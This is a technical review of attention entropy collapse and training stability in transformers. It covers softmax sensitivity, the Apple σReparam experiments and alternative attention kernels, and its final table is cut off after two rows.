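# Sharp Attention and Training Stability in Transformers: Entropy Collapse and Gradient Sensitivity

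## Attention weights, entropy and sensitivity

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models and in many image and speech systems. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Tokens exchange information in the attention layers, where each token receives a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The network computes these weights anew for every input. A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights.

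The attention weights in a head add up to one, so the head can only give one token more weight by giving the others less. A head with nearly all its weight on a single token can pick out one word from a thousand. But very concentrated attention also tends to appear in training runs where the loss (the error measure that training is supposed to lower) spikes or diverges. It is not obvious whether the concentration causes this instability or only accompanies it.

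### From scores to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer and set out the version of attention that most models still use. Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, compares this to a memory with lookup by content, in which the keys are addresses, the values are the data stored there, and the query is the request.

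Suppose a head uses queries and keys with four coordinates, and a token with query (2, 1, 0, 1) can attend to three tokens with keys (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 2 and 0. The head divides these by the square root of the number of coordinates, here 2, which gives attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Without this division, a wide head would begin training with very large scores, because the variance of a dot product grows in proportion to the number of coordinates if they have roughly unit variance.

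The softmax function then turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

τ is the temperature, which is 1 in a standard transformer. At τ = 1, the exponentials in the example are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 60, the head would output about 16.9. At τ = 1/4, the same scores give weights of 0.982, 0.018 and less than 0.001, and the output is 10.2, close to the first token's value of 10.

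Halving the temperature has the same effect on the weights as doubling every score. A network can therefore sharpen its attention during training by increasing the norms of its queries and keys, even with τ fixed at 1.

### Attention entropy

The usual measure of concentration is the Shannon entropy of one row of weights, H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j. It equals log N when N tokens share the weight equally, and 0 when one token has all the weight (a "one-hot" row). The example row has entropy 0.83 at τ = 1 and 0.09 at τ = 1/4, against a maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Exponentiating the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens with substantial weight, about 2.3 at τ = 1 and 1.1 at τ = 1/4.

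In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) average the entropy over all rows of an attention matrix. This average is convenient to track, but a moderate value can come either from rows that all have moderate entropy or from a mixture of one-hot and uniform rows. The maximum entropy also depends on N, so raw entropies are hard to compare between short and long inputs.

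Low entropy requires widely spread scores. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) contains a short proof that if one of N tokens holds weight 1 − ε, the gap between the highest and lowest scores must be at least log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For one token to hold 99% of the weight among 1,024 tokens, that gap must be at least about 11.5. Conversely, *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) notes that when the top score leads every other by Δ, the other tokens together hold at most (N − 1)e^(−Δ) of the weight. A lead of about 11.5 is therefore also enough to reach 99%, and the leftover weight shrinks exponentially as the lead grows.

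### How strongly the weights respond

Entropy describes where the weights are. How much they change when the scores change is a separate property, and one can work it out from the logarithm of a single weight:

log p_i = s_i/τ − log Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

A small increase in score s_j raises the second term at the rate p_j/τ. It raises the first term, at the rate 1/τ, only if j and i are the same token. Multiplying through by p_i turns the change in the logarithm into the change in the weight itself, so ∂p_i/∂s_j is p_i(1 − p_i)/τ when i = j and −p_i p_j/τ otherwise. In matrix form this is the softmax Jacobian:

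J = (1/τ)(diag(p) − ppᵀ)

Here diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the matrix of products p_i p_j. Each column of J sums to zero because any weight one token gains must come from the others.

*Attention Is All You Need* suggests that large scores push softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. The formula confirms this, since every entry of the matrix nears 0 when one weight nears 1. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) makes an exception for the top-scoring token, but that token's diagonal entry, p(1 − p)/τ, also nears 0.

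Most of this literature summarizes the matrix with a single number, the spectral norm. This is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

- Two tied tokens, with weights (1/2, 1/2). The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. Raising one score while lowering the other by the same amount gives the strongest response, and the spectral norm of J is 1/(2τ).
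- Two tokens with weights (0.99, 0.01). Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, work out the norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ for weights (1 − ε, ε) as 2ε(1 − ε). That makes the norm of J about 0.02/τ, some 25 times smaller than at a tie.
- N equal weights. Now diag(p) − ppᵀ multiplies any change that sums to zero by 1/N, and cancels a change that adds the same amount to every score. The norm is 1/(Nτ), or 0.001/τ for a thousand tokens.

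So the response is weak at both extremes of entropy and strongest when two tokens compete for nearly all the weight. The worked example, with scores 2, 1 and 0, passes through these regimes as the temperature falls:

| Temperature τ | Attention weights | Entropy | Spectral norm of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.419, 0.326, 0.254 | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
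| 1/4 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Entropy falls all the way down the table, while sensitivity rises and then drops. Lower entropy therefore doesn't consistently mean either higher or lower sensitivity across the whole range.

A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant covers all inputs, while the local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input and, for a smooth function, equals the norm of the Jacobian there. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax at τ = 1 has a global constant of 1/2, though much earlier work had assumed 1. The absolute values of the entries in row i of the Jacobian, diag(p) − ppᵀ, sum to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its columns. The spectral norm is at most the geometric mean of the largest row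 sum and the largest column sum, so it is also at most 1/2.

With more than two tokens, no row reaches 1/2 in the spectral norm because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but a row can come very close. Nair's example has ten tokens, two with score 0 and eight with score −20, and gives 0.49999995.

At temperature τ the global Lipschitz constant becomes 1/(2τ), so lowering τ always increases a head's worst-case sensitivity. Away from ties, however, sensitivity eventually falls as τ decreases. With two tokens at τ = 0.1, the norm of J is 5 if their scores tie and about 0.0009 if one score leads by 1. A low-temperature head therefore responds very little to small score changes on most inputs and very strongly on a few. Much of the apparent disagreement about sharp attention disappears once each claim is identified as being about the worst case or the typical case.

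The choice of norm also matters. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) measures the total change in weight, summed over tokens, relative to the largest score change on any single token. By that measure, a uniform row over an even number of tokens has the maximum possible sensitivity, 1/τ, regardless of N. If half the scores rise by a small amount and the other half fall by the same amount, each weight changes only slightly, but the sizes of the N changes add up. The spectral norm is small for the same row because it compares Euclidean lengths, and a small change to every score makes a long vector when N is large.

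In this norm, a row with more than half its weight on one token has sensitivity 4p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the top weight. When the top weight is half or less, concentration reduces sensitivity only slightly. In three early-training runs of 774-million-parameter language models, Emadi saw entropy drop from 0.987 to 0.726 of its maximum, while the median row kept at least 99.5% of the largest possible sensitivity in every sampled layer. A minority of rows, some with top weights near 0.9, became much less sensitive. The runs lasted only 2,000 updates, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models, but they show that attention can sharpen a good deal without most rows losing their sensitivity.

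### Two routes for the gradient

Training adjusts W_Q, W_K and W_V according to the gradient of the loss, and that gradient has to pass through the attention layer. For one query the head's output is o = Σ_j p_j v_j, where v_j is the value of token j. A small change in the output has two parts:

do = Σ_j p_j dv_j + Σ_j dp_j v_j

The first part is the value route, in which the weights are fixed and the values change. The attention matrix P governs this route. The second part is the score route, in which the values are fixed and the weights change. The weights can change only through the scores, so the softmax Jacobian governs this route.

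Yudin and colleagues show that the derivative of a head's output with respect to W_V has norm at most ‖P‖‖X‖, where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of input vectors and the bars denote spectral norms. The norm of P is 1 when every row is uniform and reaches √N, where N is the number of tokens, when every query puts all its weight on the same token. Concentrated attention therefore does not stop gradients from reaching W_V, and may make them larger.

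For W_Q the limit, at τ = 1, is

(1/√d) ‖W_V‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖X‖³ × (the largest norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the rows)

where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The limit for W_K is the same with W_Q in place of W_K. If a row is exactly one-hot its last factor is zero, and *Echo* (2026) includes a proof that the derivative of the output with respect to the query is then exactly zero as well. These are upper limits, so a small one guarantees a small derivative and a large one guarantees nothing.

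The sizes of the keys and queries also affect that product. A change in a query is multiplied by the keys before it reaches the softmax, and a change in a key is multiplied by the queries. Doubling both W_Q and W_K therefore makes every score four times larger. If one token already leads, this sharpens the row and may block almost all of the gradient through the scores. If two tokens tie, they still tie and the Jacobian is unchanged, so the weights respond four times as strongly to a change in the input.

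This is also why the constant of 1/2 does not carry over from softmax to attention as a whole. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero, so all its scores are zero and its attention is uniform, however large the other tokens' vectors are. When that token's vector changes slightly, its output changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the other vectors, which has no upper limit. Real transformers normalise the vectors that enter attention, and bounding the inputs makes the constant finite, but it then depends on the size of the inputs and of the weight matrices.

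The gradient through the attention scores can also vanish for a reason unrelated to sharpness. If all the tokens have the same vector, moving weight between them doesn't change the attention output. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved that with uniform attention and identical tokens, the expected squared gradients for W_Q and W_K are exactly zero, while the derivative of the layer's output with respect to W_V generally is not.

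### Two collapses, and two meanings of stability

In rank collapse, all token vectors converge towards a single common vector. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens extremely fast as depth grows when attention layers are stacked on their own. Skip connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged, largely prevent it in real transformers.

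Entropy collapse lies at the other end of the scale. The name comes from Zhai and colleagues, who saw attention entropy fall to near zero in runs whose loss oscillated or diverged. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes a version that exists before training starts, in which large random query and key matrices concentrate each row's attention on a few arbitrary tokens, whatever the input. Such a head is sharp but useless, because a model needs to be able to focus on one token for one input and a different token for another. Low entropy alone does not show that a head can do this.

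Authors in this literature use "stability" in two senses without always distinguishing them. One is insensitivity to perturbation, meaning that a small change in the input or the scores produces a small change in the output. Jacobians and Lipschitz constants measure this. Emadi further distinguishes the sensitivity of one layer, the sensitivity of the whole stack, and the way gradients travel back through the layers, and points out that a bound on a single layer's sensitivity does not provide a bound for the stack.

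The other meaning is steady training, without loss spikes or divergence, over a wide range of learning rates and random seeds. Theorists most often relate this meaning to loss curvature, the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Many papers call this curvature "sharpness", which is easy to confuse with sharp attention. On a bowl-shaped loss ½λx², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x by (1 − ηλ)x. That shrinks x only if λ is below 2/η, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature must be below 200. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the general rule from classical theory, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step when the curvature is below 2/η.

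*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments on real networks in which the parameters begin to oscillate with growing swings once curvature exceeds 2/η, but training does not diverge entirely. The 2/η threshold applies to plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and the optimisers used to train transformers have their own thresholds.

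Nothing above connects the two meanings. A one-hot row is completely insensitive to small score changes, yet a head stuck in that state may be unable to learn. A small Jacobian also doesn't mean that the attention weights can't move far. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attacker who alters the input can shift its attention weights.

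A head that moves all its weight from one token to another as the input gradually changes must pass through a tie. If only those two tokens are in contention, its sensitivity at the tie is 1/(2τ). Whether this sensitivity does any harm depends on how often real inputs land near a tie, how large the queries and keys have grown, and what the optimiser does with the resulting gradients. The experiments examine these questions from several angles to find out whether attention that can focus must also be fragile.

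## The 2023 Apple experiments on entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues at Apple, who named entropy collapse, first saw it in a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of small square patches. They trained the model on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. With a well-tuned recipe, the loss oscillated early in training as entropy dipped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy in every layer fell to near zero and training diverged. They also saw low entropy and unstable training occur together in speech recognition, machine translation and self-supervised image models, which learn from images without labels.

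Fast-growing weights could cause both entropy collapse and unstable training, so seeing the two together does not show that collapse destabilises training. To test whether it does, the Apple researchers forced entropy down partway through a run that was otherwise going well.

### Cutting the temperature in mid-training

The group trained ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer whose patches are 16 pixels wide, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate rose during a 20-epoch warmup and then stayed constant. At the start of a chosen epoch, the group cut the temperature of every attention head from 1 to 0.1 and left it there.

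After a cut at epoch 10, halfway through warmup, attention entropy in the first layer dropped to near zero. Loss curvature rose above the level at which theory predicts divergence, and training became unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, entropy fell less far and then recovered. Curvature stayed under the threshold and the model went on learning, though it finished with lower accuracy than a run without a cut. Cuts at epochs 30 and 80 went the same way. (The paper is inconsistent about epoch 20, which it places with both the failures and the recoveries.)

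The size of the cut also mattered. At epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused collapse and instability, while temperatures between 0.16 and 1 caused only a moderate dip in entropy, from which the model recovered. To check whether any sudden change would destabilize the model early in training, the group also raised the temperature to 100. Accuracy dropped but the model recovered, so the direction of the change matters as well as its suddenness.

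The curvature evidence needs more care because these runs used AdamW, a version of Adam and the usual optimiser for transformers. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by that gradient's recent typical size, so all parameters take steps of roughly similar length. Its stability threshold is (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where η is the learning rate and β₁ controls how much weight past gradients get in the running average. With the common choice β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, compared with 2/η for plain gradient descent.

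That threshold applies to the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian after rescaling each parameter by the typical gradient size that Adam divides by. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that the largest eigenvalue of this matrix typically settles at 38/η when Adam trains on the full dataset. Zhai and colleagues plotted the ordinary Hessian against the same threshold. The gradients of individual parameters are usually much smaller than 1, so dividing by them increases the curvature. A run that crosses the threshold on the ordinary measure should therefore cross it on the preconditioned one too, so the finding for epoch 10 probably stands. The runs that stayed below the threshold are less informative, because their preconditioned curvature may have been above it. The group also measured curvature only once per epoch, about every 310 updates, which is too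 infrequent to show whether curvature rose before the loss went wrong.

In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked the right quantity, preconditioned curvature, in language models of up to 3 billion parameters. At a deliberately high learning rate, their 8-layer model trained smoothly, while the 16-layer and 32-layer models had large curvature spikes during warmup, crossed the threshold and diverged. This is good evidence, at a much larger scale, for the link between curvature and instability. It provides little evidence about entropy, since they varied the models' depth and did not manipulate attention.

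### Why the temperature test leaves the cause open

Lowering the temperature changes more than the entropy. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes every score in a head ten times larger. Scaling W_Q and W_K each by √10, or about 3.2, has the same effect on the scores and is closer to what happens when attention collapses on its own. Both changes produce the same attention weights and therefore the same entropy.

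The gradients differ, however. The derivative of a score with respect to W_Q is proportional to the key divided by the temperature. The temperature cut makes this derivative ten times larger. The equivalent growth in the weights makes it only 3.2 times larger, because the key is 3.2 times larger and the temperature is unchanged. Loss curvature depends partly on the square of this derivative, so that part is ten times higher after the temperature cut than after the weight growth.

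Cutting the temperature early therefore both lowers entropy and amplifies gradients, so the experiment can't show which effect did the damage. The control at temperature 100 has the same problem in reverse, since it raises entropy but also makes the attention weights less sensitive to the scores. Lowering the temperature while reducing the learning rate of W_Q and W_K to compensate might separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

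Entropy collapse in these experiments also tended to occur alongside large gradients, even though a one-hot attention row blocks the gradient through the scores. The large gradients could have come through the values, or through rows where two tokens were still tied for the highest score.

Zhai and colleagues write in their conclusion that it is "unclear if there is a causal relationship" between entropy collapse and instability, which seems right. The interventions show that forcing attention to become very sharp early in training can destabilise a model, but not that unstable runs usually begin this way. Later experiments on failed runs provide more direct evidence on that question.

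### A floor under the entropy

The group also proved how far entropy can fall for weights of a given size. Let σ be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of token vectors. With N tokens, every row of attention weights has entropy

H ≥ log(1 + (N − 1)β) + σ√(N(N − 1)) β / (1 + (N − 1)β)

where β = exp(−σ√(N/(N − 1))). The theorem leaves out the usual division of the scores by √d, which would make σ smaller by that factor.

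Each row of scores has a Euclidean length of at most σ, so the group used Lagrange multipliers to find the N scores within that limit that give the lowest entropy. One score is high and the other N − 1 are equal and low. The scores average zero, because adding a constant to all of them would increase their length without changing the attention weights. The high score exceeds the others by σ√(N/(N − 1)), so β is the attention weight of a low-scoring token divided by that of the high-scoring one. Substituting these scores into the entropy formula gives the bound. Some inputs and model weights reach it exactly, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

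For 100 tokens, where the maximum entropy is log 100 ≈ 4.61, the formula gives:

| σ | Lowest possible entropy | Top weight at that entropy | Tokens with substantial weight (exponentiated entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.03 | 99 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 0.61 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 1.05 |

At σ = 1 the head's attention must stay close to uniform, while at σ = 10 the head can put nearly all its attention on one token. For large σ, the lower bound on entropy shrinks roughly in proportion to Nσe^(−σ), so moderate growth in the weights is enough to bring it close to zero.

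But a low floor doesn't mean that entropy will collapse, because a head with any σ attends uniformly if its scores are equal. Entropy can be far above the floor in a newly initialised head. One example is a ViT-B/16 head with 64-coordinate queries and keys, and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the value in the group's main vision recipes. If its input is 100 independent random tokens with 768 coordinates of unit variance, its scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, and its entropy is about 4.56, close to the maximum. The floor is less than a millionth, because σ is above 25 even after the division by √d.

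The theorem is therefore most useful for ruling out collapse when σ is small. When σ is large, attention can be anything from uniform to one-hot. Since σ can be large from the first step of an ordinary run, the bound can't predict whether or when collapse will happen.

### How σReparam works

The group's remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ/σ(W)) W

Here σ(W) is the spectral norm of W, and γ is a single number that the network learns along with its other parameters. For example, if W has singular values 8, 4 and 1 and γ is 2, then Ŵ has singular values 2, 1 and 0.25.

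At each training step, the method goes as follows:

1. Estimate σ(W) by power iteration. The program stores two unit vectors, u and v, for each matrix. It multiplies v by W and rescales the result to length 1 to get a new u, then multiplies u by Wᵀ and rescales to get a new v. Repeating this turns the pair towards the direction that W stretches most. W changes little between steps, so one round per step is enough, and uᵀWv is the estimate.
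2. Divide W by the estimate, which brings its norm to about 1, and multiply by γ. The layer uses the resulting Ŵ.
3. Update W and γ by gradient descent or another optimiser. Changes to W alter the relative sizes and directions of the matrix's singular components, but the norm of Ŵ changes only through γ.

After training, one can compute Ŵ once and store it, so the finished model runs at its usual speed. During training, a step of the speech model took 450 milliseconds with either σReparam or layer normalisation, the standard operation that rescales each token's vector to a fixed size. A step of one translation model took 2,200 milliseconds with σReparam, compared with 1,700 to 1,800 with layer normalisation.

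σReparam changes how quickly the norms can grow, but it does not cap them or guarantee a minimum entropy. Since γ can take any value, the network can still represent every matrix it could before.

This is useful mainly because of Adam, which divides out the size of each gradient and so moves every entry of a matrix by roughly the learning rate η per step. If every entry of a w × w update is +η or −η, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is ηw. The update's spectral norm is at least this number divided by √w, or η√w. This lower bound is 8η for a layer of width 64 and 32η for one of width 1,024. The spectral norm of a wide layer's weights can therefore grow much faster than that of a narrow layer's at the same learning rate.

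Real gradients are noisy, which makes Adam's steps smaller. Zhai and colleagues model the gradient of each entry as a mean μ plus noise with variance n², and prove that the ideal Adam update has norm at least

√w × √(1 − the average over all entries of n²/(μ² + n²))

times the learning rate. If the noise variance equals the squared mean everywhere, the bound for width 1,024 falls from 32 to about 23. It still grows with √w.

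The true growth may be faster. If the signs in every row either match those in the first row or are all reversed, the spectral norm reaches ηw, or 1,024η in the wide layer. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) treats gradients in wide networks as close to this pattern. It calculates that an n × n update with a norm of about 1 has entries of size about 1/n, while an initial weight matrix with the same norm has entries of about 1/√n, so an update can change the norm a lot even when its entries are tiny.

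With σReparam, the norm depends only on γ, a single number that Adam changes by about η per step regardless of the layer's width. This argument does not apply to the group's simplest ImageNet recipe, which used LARS, an optimiser that already adjusts for the size of the gradients in each layer.

### What σReparam gained and what it cost

The clearest stability result comes from ImageNet runs in eight settings, which combined two learning rates, two batch sizes (the number of images per update) and either no warmup or five epochs of it. The standard model diverged in every setting except the original, well-tuned one. With σReparam in every linear layer and no layer normalisation, the model converged in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

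This is strong evidence that σReparam makes training less fragile. It is weaker evidence about the role of entropy, because the method acts on every matrix in the network, not only W_Q and W_K. In the self-supervised experiments, some runs failed because of very large gradients in the early layers, and others because entropy collapsed later in training. Freezing the layer that turns image patches into vectors prevented the early failures but not the later ones. σReparam protected against both, so its success in a given run doesn't show that entropy collapse would otherwise have made that run fail.

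The gains in translation came with a measurable loss. The group trained English–German models with equal numbers of layers in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and the decoder, which generates the translation. They tested layer normalisation before each block (pre-LN) and after it (post-LN), as well as DeepNorm, a form of post-LN that rescales the skip connections and initial weights according to the model's depth. The table gives BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, with the number of failed runs out of three in brackets.

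| Layers in each half | Pre-LN | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28.8 (0) | 29.0 (1) | 28.7 (0) | 29.2 (0) | 28.6 (0) |
| 50 | 28.5 (0) | none (3) | 28.5 (0) | 29.2 (0) | 28.3 (0) |
| 100 | 28.3 (0) | none (3) | none (3) | 29.2 (2) | 28.0 (0) |

At 100 layers, two of the three DeepNorm runs diverged, with clear entropy collapse. With σReparam added, all three runs converged, but their average score was 28.0 BLEU, compared with 29.2 for the one DeepNorm run that had converged without it. At 50 layers, DeepNorm was already stable, and adding σReparam lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU. More tuning might recover some of this loss, since the group adjusted only the learning rate for σReparam.

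σReparam did not rescue the 100-layer post-LN model. Its gradients vanished on their way back through the layers, and only careful initialisation fixed that. Pre-LN, meanwhile, never failed at any depth, kept its entropy steady without σReparam, and scored slightly higher at 100 layers than DeepNorm with σReparam. The extra depth bought nothing either, since the 18-layer DeepNorm model also scored 29.2. So the 100-layer runs are a useful stress test, but they are not a case where anyone needed σReparam to get a better translator.

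In the group's one language-modelling experiment, a 32-layer model trained stably on WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, without entropy collapse, with or without σReparam. The group suspected that collapse is less likely when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Later learning-rate tests on language models are therefore better evidence of σReparam's value there. In reinforcement learning, *TQL* (2026) reports that σReparam reduces entropy collapse, though not consistently, in transformers that estimate future reward.

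### A fixed cap on the norms

With γ fixed at 1, σReparam becomes ordinary spectral normalisation, which holds every weight matrix at a spectral norm of 1. In the group's test, a vision transformer with this constraint trained stably but reached only 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.2% for σReparam.

Those two runs used different recipes. The 82.2% run lasted 300 epochs, with warmup and a smoothly falling learning rate, while the capped run lasted 250 epochs and had neither. A σReparam run with nearly the same recipe as the capped one scored 81.9%, still 12 points higher, so the recipe accounts for very little of the difference.

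This contrast is probably the group's best evidence on expressivity. Both methods normalise the weights and both trained stably. The main difference is whether the network can learn the scale of its weights. In the speech experiments, the cap harmed the fit to the training data as well as performance on new data. The capped model's training loss stopped at 160.4, while σReparam's reached 37.5. On the easier validation set, the capped model got 42.6% of words wrong, against 6.4% for σReparam. Adding layer normalisation after each block reduced the capped model's error to 20.3%, but σReparam with the same addition got 6.1%.

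It is harder to say how much of this is due to attention. The entropy bound suggests that small W_Q and W_K keep attention spread out unless the token vectors are long, which would stop a head from selecting particular tokens. But the cap also applied to the value matrices and the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), and limiting those could hurt just as much. The group did not report a run with the cap on queries and keys alone.

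The level of the cap also matters. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from a 145-million-parameter language model and capped the norm of each weight matrix, rescaled to allow for its shape. The model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly with a cap of 1, and 36.2% with a cap of 8 and the same amount of training text. With a cap of 16, it matched the 39.4% of a well-tuned standard model but needed four times as much text. Without a cap, the modified model diverged.

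Fixing the norm does not always hurt performance either. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, held the norm of each hidden weight matrix at a constant set by the layer's shape, and adjusted the optimiser to maintain this constraint. Their model outperformed versions trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that limits the norm of each update but lets the norm of the weights drift. When they varied the constant, a moderate value of about twice the basic scale worked best. The 12-point drop on ImageNet is therefore evidence against a cap of 1 in a network without layer normalisation, and a looser or better-chosen limit might have led to a much smaller drop.

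## Softmax and its alternatives in LLaMA-1B and a small attention-only model

σReparam slows the growth of the scores but leaves softmax in place. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, instead changed the function that turns scores into weights. They blame entropy collapse on what they call variance sensitivity, meaning that softmax concentrates its weights as the scores in a row spread further apart. Their main alternative, the ReLU kernel, ignores the overall size of the queries and keys.

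### The ReLU kernel

The ReLU kernel replaces every negative coordinate of the queries and keys with zero, takes their dot products, and divides each one by the row's total, without using an exponential. In the earlier example, with query (2, 1, 0, 1), the keys become (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

Doubling the length of every query and key makes each dot product four times larger. If each weight is a dot product divided by the total, the weights stay the same because the total also becomes four times larger. Under softmax, the same doubling raises the top weight from 0.665 to 0.982.

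Researchers developed kernels of this kind to reduce the computation that attention requires. Without the exponential, a network can add up its keys and values once and reuse the result for every query, so computation grows in proportion to the input length rather than its square. Hong and Lee wanted to know whether such kernels also make training more stable.

### The training runs

In their larger experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language-model design from Meta, for 10,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens of text, in sequences of 768 tokens. They used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and clipped the gradient norm at 1, scaling any longer gradient down to length 1.

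With softmax, entropy fell steadily while the gradient norm rose, and the training loss ended higher than with the alternatives. The paper describes this run both as diverging and as converging to a higher loss. The ReLU kernel and QK-LayerNorm, a form of QK-Norm that keeps softmax, kept entropy higher and gradients smaller. In a second language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, softmax entropy in the first layer fell almost to zero on WikiText-103. Zhai and colleagues saw no collapse in their 32-layer model on the same dataset, so the training recipe or architecture must matter too.

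The small model consists solely of five attention layers and takes sequences of 20 three-dimensional tokens. Each sequence contains example pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule y = w·x, with a new random w for each sequence, and the model has to predict y for a new x. With softmax, attention entropy dropped to zero early in training, and at the same step the gradient exploded and the loss spiked. Collapse therefore doesn't require feed-forward layers or a large model.

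Hong and Lee then trained the small model with plain stochastic gradient descent at 19 learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, five times at each rate. To measure learning-rate sensitivity, they took the final loss at each rate, capped it at the loss before training, subtracted the method's best loss at any rate, and averaged the results. A score of zero would mean every rate worked equally well. For scale, a model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 3 on this task.

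| Method | Learning-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 |
| Softmax over a local window | 2.20 |
| σReparam | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

The sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels work like the ReLU kernel but use smooth functions that are always positive. The sigmoid kernel still makes each row sum to one, unlike the sigmoid attention in some other models. Both kernels kept entropy high in the runs Hong and Lee plotted, yet their sensitivity is much closer to softmax's than to the ReLU kernel's. High entropy alone evidently does not make a model tolerant of different learning rates.

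The measure also counts slow learning as sensitivity. A run that barely improves because its learning rate is tiny gets nearly the same penalty as one that diverges. Part of the ReLU kernel's advantage could therefore come from learning faster at low rates, and the averages alone can't separate this effect from better stability at high rates.

The poor result for σReparam is weak evidence about its value in large models, because its main theoretical benefit applies to wide layers trained with Adam, and these layers were three coordinates wide and trained without it. QK-LayerNorm's good result may not hold without limits on its learned gains, which multiply the normalised queries and keys. When Hong and Lee left these gains unclipped, the gains grew rapidly in some layers and entropy fell there.

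### Why larger scores lower entropy

The effect of scale on softmax follows from a short calculation. Take fixed numbers x_1, …, x_N and let the scores be s·x_i, so that s sets their scale and 1/s acts as a temperature. Write Z for the sum of exp(s x_i), and m for the average of x under the attention weights, Σ p_i x_i. Since log p_i = s x_i − log Z, the entropy is

H = log Z − s m

The derivative of log Z with respect to s is m, and the derivative of s m is m + s (dm/ds). The two m's cancel, which leaves −s (dm/ds). Each weight changes at the rate p_i(x_i − m), so dm/ds = Σ p_i(x_i − m)x_i, and this is the variance of x under the weights. Therefore

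dH/ds = −s Var_p(x)

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) includes a proof of the same result in terms of temperature, dH/dτ = Var_p(scores)/τ³.

Increasing the scale s lowers entropy unless all the scores are equal, but the rate depends on s. If x is (2, 1, 0), entropy falls at a rate of 0.42 per unit of s when s = 1, 0.32 when s = 2 and 0.08 when s = 4. The fall slows because the variance of the scores under the attention weights shrinks once one token has nearly all the weight.

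Hong and Lee tested the effect on 200 random keys, drawing the scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The maximum entropy for 200 tokens is log 200 ≈ 5.3.

| σ | Softmax entropy | Tokens with substantial weight (exponentiated entropy) | ReLU-kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 134 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 40 | 4.9 |
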